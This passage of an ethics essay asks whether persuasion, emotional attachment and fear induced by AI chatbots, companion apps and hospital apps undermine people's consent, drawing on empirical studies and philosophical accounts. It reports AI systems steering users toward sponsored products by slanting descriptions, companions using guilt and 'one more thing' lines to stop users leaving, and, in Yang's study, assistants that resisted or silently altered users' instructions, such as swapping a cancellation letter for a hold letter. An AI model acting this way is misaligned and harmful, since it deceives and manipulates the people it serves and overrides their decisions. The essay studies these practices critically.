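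The false claims and the unenthusiastic descriptions of unsponsored books misdirected people's deliberation instead. A reader who compared five books using those descriptions was weighing reasons, but the chatbot had slanted them in favor of the sponsored books.

The clearest example of a cue that worked unnoticed was a book's position. When the chatbot showed sponsored books first and described all the books neutrally, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored one, only about seven points above chance, and hardly anyone could say which books the system had favoured. The persuasive chatbots may also have used subtler cues, such as length. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. A reader might take a longer description as a sign of a good match, or might simply learn more from it.

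The effect of piling up claims is just as ambiguous. Hackenburg and colleagues give three explanations that they cannot distinguish with their data. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a larger number of claims might be more likely to include one that a particular listener finds convincing. In either case, the listener is weighing reasons. The third possibility is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This shortcut is sensible when arguments take effort to find, but poor when the speaker can produce dozens in seconds.

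The AI systems' long, rapid messages may also have left people little chance to think of objections, like the messages that exhausted Jane. Hackenburg and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, yet the AI systems' effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. Five to ten months later, 14% of the AI effect remained, compared with 5% of the human effect. But this comparison is weak evidence, because the AI effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

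The donation result is even harder to interpret. The system's instructions called for concrete facts, but people rated it above the canvassers on every tactic the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion and making them anticipate regret. Either the system did more than supply facts, or people who felt convinced rated it highly on every tactic.

Better experiments could separate some of these routes. Researchers could keep the number of claims fixed and vary their quality. If ten weak claims changed as many minds as ten good ones, people would not be weighing them. Slowing the AI systems down also changed the length of their messages and the number of claims. To test whether people were overwhelmed, researchers could keep the long messages and give some readers several minutes to think before replying.

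Researchers could measure the effect of selective claims by giving some people the information the chatbot left out. In the bookshop case, one group would read equally full descriptions of all five books before choosing, and another would read only the chatbot's descriptions. The difference between the groups' choices would show roughly how many depended on the chatbot's selective claims.

### True reasons that mislead

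Even if such tests showed that a chatbot had persuaded people using only true claims, which they had weighed, *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) argues that this could still be manipulation. In its example, Anna and Bob discuss the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice, and she knows facts about fetal development that would probably give Bob doubts about her position. She thinks those doubts would be a mistake, so she keeps the facts to herself. Everything she says is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

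Breakey calls this rational manipulation if Bob had no compelling reason to expect it. He thinks it disrespects Bob because Bob didn't agree to a discussion on those terms, Anna worked around his reasoning instead of engaging with it, and she took over a judgement that was his to make. Calming down and thinking harder wouldn't protect Bob, because he would still be missing the same facts.

Bob's expectations are crucial. Most people expect a car salesperson to give only one side, so leaving out the other side isn't rational manipulation. But a buyer whose best friend is the salesperson may expect to hear the drawbacks. A chatbot that offers to help someone find a book she will love seems closer to the friend, at least until she reads a warning to the contrary. Breakey accepts that a persuader who is short of time may stick to her best points, but says this excuse doesn't apply in a long discussion.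 An AI system that makes 37 claims in about 15 minutes surely has time to include one that weakens its case.

The bookshop chatbot doesn't quite meet Breakey's definition, which requires the persuader to believe what she is arguing for. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so nobody thought they were the best ones. This hardly makes the chatbot's persuasion more acceptable, and Breakey says that arguments outside his definition may be wrong for the same reasons as those within it.

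When Breakey says that rational manipulation disrespects consent, he means Bob's consent to the way Anna argues with him. That doesn't settle whether Bob's consent to a later transaction is valid. If a hospital's app doesn't mention that an operation is painful, the patient's consent is in doubt because the hospital had a duty to tell her. A charity's chatbot might not mention that another charity does similar work more cheaply. That may wrong a donor who thought she was getting impartial advice, but her consent to the gift is probably valid, since few people expect a charity to advertise its rivals.

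Mitchell and Douglas, in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (2024), argue more broadly that rational persuasion can be a pro tanto wrong. They start with uncontroversial examples, in which someone sets out to change another person's attitude only by giving her reasons, and succeeds because she recognises some of them. They argue that even these cases can have features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong, and that such features are especially likely online.

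Targeting is one such feature of online communication. Mitchell argues elsewhere that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead an audience, even if the communicator uses only rational persuasion. For instance, an app might tell patients who worry about missing work that recovery is quick, and patients who worry about pregnancy that the operation is reliable, while leaving out the drawback that would bother each group most. A printed leaflet is harder to slant this way because every patient reads the same one and critics can see what it omits.

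McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, worries less about any single conversation than about who supplies the arguments. People can't think of every argument for themselves, so they rely on what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", which includes the media, universities and conversations with other people. AI systems can produce enormous numbers of arguments, but only a few organisations have the resources to build and run them. If those organisations came to supply most of the arguments, someone could carefully weigh everything she heard and still end up with a lopsided view. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, similarly says that the better argument can win in politics only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

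Jane could face this problem without anyone trying to manipulate her. She might check the hospital's app against a chatbot at home and then a health website, not knowing that all three use the same company's model. This overlap is a good reason for her to get advice elsewhere, but a weak reason to call her consent invalid, since her surgeon didn't arrange it and may have told her everything he knows.

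### A well-supported change of mind

The obvious reply to these worries is that deliberation is meant to produce well-supported changes of mind. Doctors have to give patients information so that it can affect their decisions. It would be odd if a patient's consent became less valid because the information convinced her.

McKenna accepts much of this. Suppose a chatbot offers good arguments for lower taxes on the rich, and someone thinks them over and becomes less sure that those taxes should rise. McKenna sees nothing irrational in this, since the person has responded to new evidence. Few people could work out most issues alone, and few have a friend who is both trustworthy and expert on everything. The people they would otherwise ask also lie, make mistakes and leave things out.

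This is a good reason to think that an AI system's persuasiveness does not by itself cast doubt on a person's agreement. If a system gave Jane twice as many true and relevant facts as her doctor had time for, at a pace she could follow, it would improve her consent. That would be so even if more patients then chose the operation.

But the reply applies only to changes of mind that are well supported. Good support can't require hearing every relevant argument, or nobody's consent would ever be valid. A more modest standard is that the claims a person relied on were true, and that whoever sought her agreement told her what she would reasonably expect to hear. A chatbot with a 30% error rate will often fail the first condition, and the bookshop's chatbot failed the second. Even the well-meaning app in Allen and colleagues' story failed the second, because it never told Jane about the pain.

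## Can emotional attachment to an AI system make consent invalid?

People often make good decisions because of what they feel. A father about to skip his daughter's concert may feel guilty and remember that he promised to go. Fear can draw a patient's attention to a danger she had been ignoring, and affection is a good reason to lend a friend money. Strong feelings don't by themselves make consent suspect, since people who marry out of love can validly consent.

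But emotions can also be mistaken. Fear fits when there is a real danger and the fear is roughly proportionate to it. Guilt fits when a person has done something wrong, and trust fits when the person she trusts is competent and on her side. An emotion that doesn't fit can mislead someone much as a false belief can. A mistaken emotion isn't enough to invalidate consent, because someone with an irrational fear of flying can still validly buy a train ticket. But if the rail company had caused her fear by inventing a plane crash, it would have got her money by deception.

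It also matters whether the person could still refuse. A mother who gives her son a kidney may say that she could never have said no. She probably means that she had an overwhelming reason to say yes, and if the doctors had told her the transplant couldn't help him, she would have kept her kidney. She would have been unable to refuse only if she would have donated even after concluding that she shouldn't. Her donation would then fail DeGrazia and Millum's condition for acting autonomously, however fitting her love for her son was.

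Consent given out of emotion is therefore doubtful if whoever sought it misled the person into feeling that emotion, or if the emotion left the person unable to act on a decision to refuse. Neither applies to the cancer patient who agreed to chemotherapy to please a younger doctor, because he knew she wasn't his daughter and he could have gone on refusing.

### Messages that make it harder to say goodbye

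AI companions are apps that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chat records, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

The researchers then tested six popular apps, using a language model to play the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each was emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none, so companion apps can evidently do without these messages.

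De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply was either neutral or one of five manipulative lines from the apps, and people could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how inclined they would be to stop using such an app.

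| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Inclination to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is "one more thing" to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Jessie demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
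| The user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Jessie needs the user and exists only for them | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

In a sixth tactic, which made up 3.2% of the manipulative replies, the app carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The experiments didn't test this tactic.

The paper's headline finding is that these messages increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the absolute increase was small. People wrote almost nothing after a neutral goodbye, and even the most effective message kept them for less than 100 seconds on average.

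People stayed partly out of curiosity about "one more thing", not because they were enjoying themselves. Anger led people to send more messages without staying noticeably longer, probably because they were telling Jessie off. Guilt explained none of the effect, but people who had known Jessie for only 15 minutes had little to feel guilty about. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative line. About three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person offered to talk again after 8 pm, even though Jessie had supposedly grabbed their arm.

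People rated all five lines as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they resented some much more than others. The most effective line, the promise of "one more thing", made them no more inclined to quit. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation, but his experiment suggests that they notice it to some extent and don't much mind it.

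Recognising manipulation may help people resist it a little. *The Prompt* (2026), an HBS AI Institute notice for one of De Freitas's talks, reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to continue a conversation out of curiosity. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, cites earlier findings that people who recognise a manipulative design still say it influences them.

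A user who stays in a chat for another minute permits little more than the company collecting more of her messages and perhaps showing her another advertisement. The promise of "one more thing" is misleading if there is nothing more to say, as in the experiment, where the researchers had scripted the line. But the screen had a button for ending the conversation, and people used it. Those who stayed have a complaint like that of the passer-by who took the flower, but the small permission they gave is probably valid, though it would be different if someone used the same trick to get a signature on a loan.

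### Do companions make people dependent?

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, farewell messages that promised "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. This suggests that curiosity doesn't depend on having a relationship with the chatbot. But it is weak evidence about someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year, and for whom guilt might matter much more. According to Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), an earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of the users of Replika, a popular companion app, have romantic relationships with their companions.

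It is hard to tell whether AI companions make people dependent, because lonely people may be more likely to use them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week study that controlled for participants' initial loneliness and dependence. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on it.

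Controlling for initial loneliness solves only part of the problem. The researchers randomly assigned how people used the chatbot and for what kind of task, but people decided how long to chat. Someone whose best friend moved away in the second week might become lonelier and so chat more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier overall.

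A smaller trial did have such a group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika for three weeks with people who played games instead. Participants were assigned at random, so prior loneliness should have been about the same in both groups. The paper cites research suggesting that relationships with chatbots take about a week of regular use to form, so three weeks should have been long enough for some attachment to develop.

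*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, across 183 participants, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. However, an average could easily hide serious dependence in a few participants. The people most attached to companions have also usually chosen to use one, often for much longer than three weeks.

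There is good evidence that an emotional message can briefly delay someone's departure, but much weaker evidence that AI companions gradually make people dependent. Neither study of dependence tested whether people could refuse anything. A better test for consent would give attached users a good reason to stop using the companion, such as a cheaper app or a refund, and see whether those who decided to stop did.

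### Paying to keep a companion

Suppose Martin has chatted with an AI companion every evening for a year and pays $15 a month for it. If he pays because the chats cheer him up, and would cancel if he needed the money for rent, his consent is as valid as a gym member's. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) acknowledges that companions might improve people's emotional wellbeing and their relationships with others, so Martin may be fond of his companion because it helps him.

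Suppose Martin starts to cancel his subscription to an AI companion and receives a message that the companion will be heartbroken. Guilt would be warranted only if cancelling could hurt something. Suppose also that the company has no evidence that its software can be hurt. If Martin believes the message and keeps paying because of it, the company got the renewal by deception, so his consent is probably invalid.

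More likely, he doesn't believe the message but feels guilty anyway. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing this doesn't change how their brains respond. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that even well-informed people may be unable to resist forming a relationship with a social robot, just as people become attached to film characters they know don't exist. But someone who can't resist an attachment may still be able to resist paying for it, as many people do when they cancel a television channel despite loving one of its series.

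A year of conversations could affect Martin's decision in ways that one sad message couldn't. He may have come to value the companion more, which gives him a reason to pay. If he has also let his friendships lapse, he would lose more by cancelling now than a year ago. He would have a grievance if the company had encouraged him to drop his friends, but he could still weigh that loss and cancel anyway. His consent is in serious doubt if he has repeatedly decided to cancel but couldn't go through with it.

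The guilt Martin feels from one message may pass overnight, but he would learn more about his attachment from a week without the companion. Automatic renewal charges him without requiring a decision, so it gives him no such pause.

Losing an AI companion can hurt badly. In 2023, Replika stopped offering erotic conversation, and Berzuk and colleagues report that the outcry was so severe that the company felt it had to post suicide prevention information. It later restored the feature for users whose relationships had begun before the change. Such a company could raise its price, knowing that some customers would pay a great deal to avoid the loss.

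Mandava and Millum's test is whether those customers have a reasonable alternative to paying. Most of them probably do, since people are normally expected to bear the end of a relationship, however painful. It is harder to say that a customer has a reasonable alternative if the loss would put him at risk of suicide.

### The fake friend

An AI companion may seem to care about a user while serving someone else's interests. In *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (2026), Erickson describes people who trust seemingly supportive AI systems whose goals conflict with their own. He lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance among the possible harms. On this argument, the user's trust is a source of power over her, and the system can reduce her autonomy while looking helpful.

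One objection is that human friends influence us in the same ways. People stay at parties because a friend looks disappointed, buy raffle tickets they don't want and choose doctors on a friend's recommendation. We don't usually think this makes their consent invalid, and a person who never let friendship influence her decisions would be a poor friend.

One reply is that human friendship is mutual. *AI and My Values* (2026) points out that human relationships hold both people accountable by making them vulnerable, whereas an AI system risks nothing. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) similarly argues that AI companions promise intimacy but rule out a genuinely reciprocal relationship. This may be a good reason to want human friends, but it doesn't explain why consent would fail. People can validly make sacrifices for those who don't love them back, just as a fan can validly buy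 a concert ticket from a singer who has never heard of her.

Erickson's argument is stronger when it concerns users' beliefs about whose interests the system serves. Suppose Neil befriends a widow to sell her a pension plan. If he describes the plan accurately and tells her about his commission, her consent to buy it seems valid, even if he visited her only to make the sale. But if he tells her he has nothing to gain, and she buys the plan because she believes him, he has deceived her about something that matters to her decision. A company that used an AI companion to sell her the plan in the same way would also have deceived her.

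Human friendship therefore shows that affection alone doesn't invalidate consent, though it doesn't excuse fake friends. It may also be easier to tell whether a person is a real friend than whether an AI system is. Someone who drives across town at midnight to help has made a sacrifice, which is some evidence of loyalty. *AI and My Values* reports that even when participants could see an AI system's reasoning, they couldn't tell whether its explanations served their interests or hidden objectives.

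### Advice from a companion

People may bring their most important decisions to an AI companion because it seems to know them well. In *AI and My Values*, 65% of participants accepted that AI can understand human values. But the paper warns that a system can perfectly mirror someone's values while acting against her interests. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) compares a chatbot to a trained salesperson, who also wins people's trust without necessarily sharing their interests.

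Professionals who give advice usually have duties that chatbots lack. In a second paper, *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), Erickson explains that doctors, lawyers and investment advisers are fiduciaries, so they must act in their clients' interests and disclose conflicts of interest. A doctor who stands to profit from a drug should tell patients so when recommending a trial of it. Someone who asks a chatbot about small-business loans has no similar assurance of learning whether payday lenders funded the chatbot. Her trust might be warranted in a human adviser who owed her loyalty, but it isn't warranted in the chatbot.

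Suppose that after a year of nightly conversations, Jane asks her AI companion whether to have the operation or the implant. If the company that runs it has no stake in her choice, her position is much like that of someone asking a well-meaning friend. The advice may be wrong, but her surgeon can still tell her what she needs to know. If her attachment makes her dismiss everything the surgeon says, the surgeon has a reason to pause and ask why. That doesn't mean she can't consent, since patients also dismiss surgeons' advice under the influence of family.

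If the clinic secretly pays the company for every patient it sends, Jane's consent is much more doubtful. The clinic knows about the payment, and Jane would want to know that advice she thought was loyal was a form of advertising. She might have gone ahead anyway, as most of the ebook buyers apparently would have, but an undisclosed payment matters more when the choice is permanent. A financial product sold by the company itself raises the same problem more directly, because the company that won her trust would also be taking her money.

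### Held to an earlier decision

A companion that stores a year of Jane's messages could also steer her back to something she no longer wants. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied AI systems that use earlier conversations as grounds for resisting or altering a user's new instruction. Yang collected 118 public reports of such problems. In one, a user put off deleting some companions after they sent messages crying and begging. These reports show that the problems occur, but not how often.

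The next experiments involved only AI models, with a program playing the user. Over ten rounds, each model discussed an executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The simulated executive then asked for a letter that contradicted the conversation, such as an offer to bring Alex back after the model and the executive had agreed that removing him was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requested letter in 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. When Yang gave five of the six models the same requests without an earlier conversation, they wrote every letter. Many of the letters written after a conversation contained changes that the executive hadn't requested, often an added apology.

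Yang then tested how people react, using 360 participants and an assistant with fully scripted replies. The participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and, with the assistant, wrote a letter supporting it. When another investor pulled out, they decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant instead produced a letter that kept the investment on hold, without pointing out the change.

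Of these 60 people, 45 sent the altered letter, 7 sent a real cancellation and 8 sent nothing. They rated their assistant no pushier than people with an obedient assistant rated theirs. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted to keep the investment on hold, but 11 still wanted to cancel it. Yang asked them only after they had sent the letter, so it isn't clear what they understood when they sent it. Some may have changed their minds anyway, since 43% of the people with an obedient assistant also came to prefer waiting.

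Participants who missed the change did not consent to keep the investment on hold, because they thought they were cancelling it. Their emotions were not the reason. The experiment took about 16 minutes, which is hardly enough time to grow attached to an assistant, and it involved no real money.

When the assistant instead openly questioned the decision before writing anything, 47% to 60% of people went on to send a letter, compared with 88% when it simply obeyed. Those it questioned could get a letter by repeating the instruction, and every letter they sent was a real cancellation. Reminding people of their own earlier reasons had no detectably different effect from questioning the decision in general terms. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that shared history itself makes people give in.

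A real companion might have more influence, because its user might care about disappointing it. Even so, if the companion openly objected to Jane cancelling her operation, she could insist. If it secretly asked the clinic to postpone the operation instead, she would think she had withdrawn her consent, while the surgeon would think she still wanted the operation. He would find out only if he asked her again.

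## Is an AI system that frightens people like a doctor who uses scare tactics?

Doctors sometimes frighten patients into accepting treatment, and few people would call every resulting operation an assault. But "scare tactics" can mean several different things, and some of them invalidate a patient's consent. The comparison with doctors therefore doesn't show that a patient frightened by an AI system has validly consented.

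Suppose Owen, who is 68, has an aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of his abdomen. It has a one in ten chance of bursting within a year, which would probably kill him. An operation would repair it, but one patient in thirty dies from it. Owen would rather wait, but his surgeon thinks he is making a mistake.

### Four ways to frighten Owen

The surgeon could simply give Owen the figures. If he had thought an aneurysm was minor, he might be terrified and decide to have the operation. His consent would be valid, because the danger is real and she had a duty to tell him. He may say that he had no choice, but having only bad options doesn't invalidate consent. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* illustrates this with two people. One has cancer and must either risk its spreading or put up with nasty treatment. An assailant will kill the other unless she "donates" a kidney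 to his sister. Only the kidney donor's consent is invalid, because another person's coercion narrowed her options. Owen's surgeon did not create the danger she is reporting.

She could also show him a film of doctors failing to save a man whose aneurysm had burst. The film is accurate and tells Owen little that he hadn't heard, but he can't stop thinking about it, and he agrees. Blumenthal-Barby proposes two sets of questions for influences of this kind in health care. Blumenthal-Barby uses the first set to judge whether an influence interferes with someone's autonomy or the validity of her consent:

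- Does it block her options or make them much more burdensome?
- Does she know that someone is deliberately influencing her, and how?
- What does she think of this kind of influence, or what would she think if she knew about it?

The other set concerns her relationship with the person influencing her:

- What could she reasonably expect from that person?
- What does that person owe her, and does this include helping her to decide for herself?
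- Would the influence damage the relationship by implying a lack of respect?

The film leaves Owen free to wait, and its purpose is obvious. His opinion of it is harder to use as a test. Blumenthal-Barby notes that a patient's attitude to an influence may depend on how it is described. A patient might object if told that her doctor quoted survival rates to make her more likely to agree, but not if told that her doctor wanted to avoid frightening her and thought the surgery suited her values. Both descriptions could be true of the same conversation, and the doctor's permission to operate can hardly depend on which one someone chooses.

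The questions about relationships are more useful for judging the doctor's conduct. Blumenthal-Barby contrasts a doctor who humbly offers such a film as the best way to convey the danger with one who shows it because he thinks his patient is an idiot, too weak and emotional to follow the reasons. The patient senses the contempt and sees the film as a scare tactic. The second doctor has treated his patient badly, but the patient has seen the same accurate film and could still refuse. If consent was valid when the doctor was respectful, it is hard to see why his contempt would make it invalid. An accurate film can still mislead, though, if there is no matching film of someone dying on the operating table. Owen needs both figures and time to think about them.

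Patients seem to dislike scare tactics even when they accept persuasion. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Considerations if Doctors Persuade Patients*, reports that Nancy Schoenborn, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues interviewed 20 older women around Baltimore. They asked about doctors who urge patients to stop having mammograms after age 74, or to leave their homes after several falls. Some women opposed persuasion whatever its benefits, while others supported it. The women were much more accepting if ignoring the advice could lead to serious harm. They were more open to hearing about other patients' experiences, but rejected guilt trips and scare tactics.

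The group was small, and the women were judging doctors' behaviour rather than the validity of anyone's consent. It is also unclear what they counted as a scare tactic. A story about another patient's broken hip can be frightening, so they may have objected only to doctors who use fear in place of information.

The surgeon could instead exaggerate and tell Owen that he will be dead by Christmas if he doesn't have the operation. Mandava and Millum call this deceptive manipulation, and it makes his consent invalid. She is in a poor position to claim that Owen would have agreed anyway if she had given him the real figure, since she presumably lied because she thought the truth wouldn't persuade him.

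The surgeon's good intentions don't make Owen's consent valid either. Blumenthal-Barby describes a doctor who mentions a psychiatric drug's risks in between its benefits, because the patient will lose the ability to make important medical decisions without it. She thinks this might be justified even though it temporarily infringes his autonomy. A good enough purpose might similarly excuse the surgeon's lie, but it wouldn't mean that Owen had given her permission.

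Finally, she could hint that she will think less of Owen if he refuses. On Joseph Millum's view in *Consent Under Pressure*, this invalidates Owen's consent only if it is a threat that is both illegitimate and controlling. In one of Millum's examples, Flora tells her idle boyfriend to pay rent or she will leave him. She may well control his decision, but she is entitled to leave, so his consent to pay is valid. Owen's surgeon isn't entitled to make his care depend on his agreement. If Owen risks only an unfriendly appointment, his consent is valid and he has a grievance. If she is the only specialist he can reach and he thinks she will stop treating him if he refuses, he has no reasonable alternative, and his consent is invalid.

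Joel Rudinow defined manipulation in 1978 as influencing someone either by deceiving him or by playing on a supposed weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Tomlinson (1986) among those who have followed this either-or approach. The definition would cover both the surgeon's exaggeration and a hint that exploited Owen's eagerness to please. But the exaggeration invalidates Owen's consent and a mild hint does not, so calling both manipulation doesn't settle whether the surgeon may operate.

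A doctor can make patients feel pressured without hinting at anything. Mandava and Millum imagine Dr Khan, who is struggling to recruit patients for a trial of a drug for high blood pressure. A colleague tells him to use the "white coat effect" by having a nurse show patients into his office and make them wait, as if seeing him were a privilege. The colleague also tells him to sit behind his desk in his coat and stethoscope and ask the patients himself to join the trial, because they don't like to say no to doctors.

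Mandava and Millum judge this plan unethical. It plays on patients' desire to please a person of high status, and the trial is unlikely to be important enough to justify that. If taking part gave patients some great benefit, such as care they couldn't otherwise afford, a plain description would probably recruit them. But Dr Khan neither lies nor threatens, so on their account the patients' consent can still be valid. This seems right only if the patients know that refusing won't affect how well he treats them. Some may not know this, and he could easily tell them.

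### From the surgeon to an app

Now suppose that the hospital's app, rather than the surgeon, frightens Owen. The same verdicts apply at first. His consent is valid if the app states the risk plainly or shows him the accurate film, and invalid if it convinces him that he will be dead by Christmas and nobody corrects this. A hint that the app will be disappointed in him should matter little unless he thinks his care depends on it. But an app differs from a surgeon in several ways.

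| Difference | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| No clear intention | How wrong the influence is, and who is to blame |
| Concern that the app may not feel | How wrong the influence is, and validity if Owen relies on the concern |
| No licence or professional duty | The need for regulation |
| Messages selected because they worked | How wrong it is to use them, and the need for regulation |
| Tailoring to the individual | How wrong the influence is, and validity if Owen cannot resist it |
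| Unlimited patience | Validity, if Owen has no fair chance to refuse |
| The same influence on millions | The need for regulation |

### Influence without intention

Perhaps nobody at the hospital wanted the app to frighten Owen. Klenk gives the example of a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of ordering a meal. If manipulation requires an intention to trick someone, it is unclear who has manipulated this user. Klenk proposes that an influence is manipulative if its purpose is to be effective but nobody chose it in order to show the person reasons. He thinks this test can apply to software because we can look at what a message is for without supposing that the software intends anything.

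Other philosophers distinguish between people and machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pepp and colleagues (2022) suggest that technologies manipulate in a looser sense than people do, and Nyholm (2022) calls technologies' influence "manipulation-like".

Human manipulators don't always have clear intentions, so the gap between people and machines is smaller than it looks. The encyclopedia describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem designed to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that for manipulation, it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets him to do it. A surgeon who alarms her patients out of habit could fit this description without realizing it.

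If the app exaggerates the risk, it undermines Owen's consent even if nobody meant to deceive him. The hospital knows that the risk is one in ten, and Owen would expect to hear it. If the app gives him different information, the hospital has failed to disclose what it owed him. Intention does affect the blame, because the surgeon who exaggerates is a liar, while a hospital that didn't check its app may only be negligent.

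### Concern that the app may not feel

The app might tell Owen that it is worried about him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy rule out appealing to reasons the persuader doesn't accept or to emotions she doesn't share. If the app feels no worry, its message breaks this rule.

A surgeon could break the rule too. After twenty years of treating aneurysms, she may feel no fear about Owen's, yet she can rightly tell him that it is frightening. In medicine, a better rule would require her to believe that the fear is warranted. An accurate warning from the app would meet this requirement if the hospital's doctors believed it, even if the app felt nothing.

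The app's professed worry is more troubling if Owen treats it as evidence that he is in danger. An experienced surgeon's worry is such evidence, because she has seen what happens to patients who wait. An app might express the same worry about a harmless cyst if it were instructed to. If Owen agrees because he thinks that something with good judgement fears for his life, he has decided on the basis of a false belief that the hospital gave him, and his consent is in doubt. If he takes the message as mere politeness, the hospital has been insincere, but this doesn't invalidate his consent.

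### No licence to lose

A doctor who terrifies her patients can lose her licence, but an app has no licence, and the company that made it may owe its users much less than a doctor owes her patients.

Oddly, this could make the app's scare tactics less wrong than a doctor's. Blumenthal-Barby suggests that most people wouldn't mind if a shopkeeper arranged a display to draw attention to expensive goods. But they might well mind if a doctor told a woman how her risk of breast cancer compared with other women's, knowing the comparison would make her more likely to take a preventive drug. This is because people expect shopkeepers to steer them and doctors to support their decisions.

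Owen will probably expect the hospital's app to behave like its doctors. Mandava and Millum discuss a similar transfer of trust. People in a district of northern Ghana told interviewers that the local research centre had always improved their health, so they assumed that whatever it proposed was good for them. Mandava and Millum imagine a new researcher who stresses his link to the centre to recruit people for a study that will mainly help his own career. He would be manipulating them, because the centre's record gives them no reason to trust his study. If his work resembled the centre's other projects, relying on the centre's reputation would be a sensible shortcut.

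A hospital that put its name on an app without checking it would be using its reputation the way the careerist researcher does. But the app's lack of a licence doesn't by itself invalidate Owen's consent, because the hospital owes him the same information whether a surgeon or an app delivers it. Licensing lets an outside body stop a bad doctor from treating anyone else, and there may be no equivalent for an app.

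### Messages selected because they worked

A hospital could let software choose its warnings by keeping whichever version gets the most patients to consent. Suppose that 60% of patients agree to surgery after reading that their aneurysm has a one in ten chance of bursting within a year, and 70% agree after reading that it could burst at any moment. Both warnings are true, but the software will keep the second, even though only the first tells patients how likely the aneurysm is to burst.

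Surgeons learn from experience in a similar way and may repeat the phrases that win agreement. But a surgeon also meets patients who misunderstood her, and she may drop a phrase because it misled them. The software would drop a misleading phrase for that reason only if someone had set it to count misunderstandings.

A message that wins such a test may still be clear and accurate. Whether Owen's consent is valid depends on what the message led him to believe, not on how the hospital chose it. The selection method does affect how careless the hospital has been. It also gives regulators a reason to ask what the software counts as success, since nobody could learn this from reading one message.

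### Tailoring and patience

Good doctors tailor what they say to each patient. If Owen cares most about being alive for his granddaughter's wedding next spring, the surgeon should explain what the operation would do to his chances. Blumenthal-Barby thinks promoting a patient's autonomy includes encouraging him to consider his options in light of his values and goals. An app that had read Owen's messages could do this well.

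The app could also find out that Owen's brother died young and bring this up whenever Owen hesitated. The reminder is relevant if his brother died of a burst aneurysm, because aneurysms can run in families, but if his brother drowned, the app is only exploiting Owen's grief. Exploiting his grief would be wrong even if it didn't sway him. It could also affect the validity of his consent, because a reminder that would only annoy most patients might leave Owen unable to act on a decision to wait. The hospital could not defend itself by saying that most people would have resisted a message designed for him.

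The surgeon has other patients to see, but the app can ask Owen again every evening. Suppose he is wavering, and each request has a one in twenty chance of getting a yes. If that chance stays the same, the app has an almost 80% chance of getting a yes within 30 evenings, because the chance that Owen refuses every time is 0.95^30, or about 21%. He could withdraw his agreement later, which makes this a little fairer, but an app designed to collect signatures would stop asking once he had signed.

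None of these requests would be hard to resist on its own. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* argues that being easy to resist is an imperfect sign that an influence leaves consent valid. In one of its examples, pressure invalidates an experienced interviewee's consent even though he could easily resist it. In another, a woman's consent is valid even though she found the influence very hard to resist. Valid consent instead requires the absence of illegitimate control, meaning pressure that deprives someone of a fair opportunity to decide freely.

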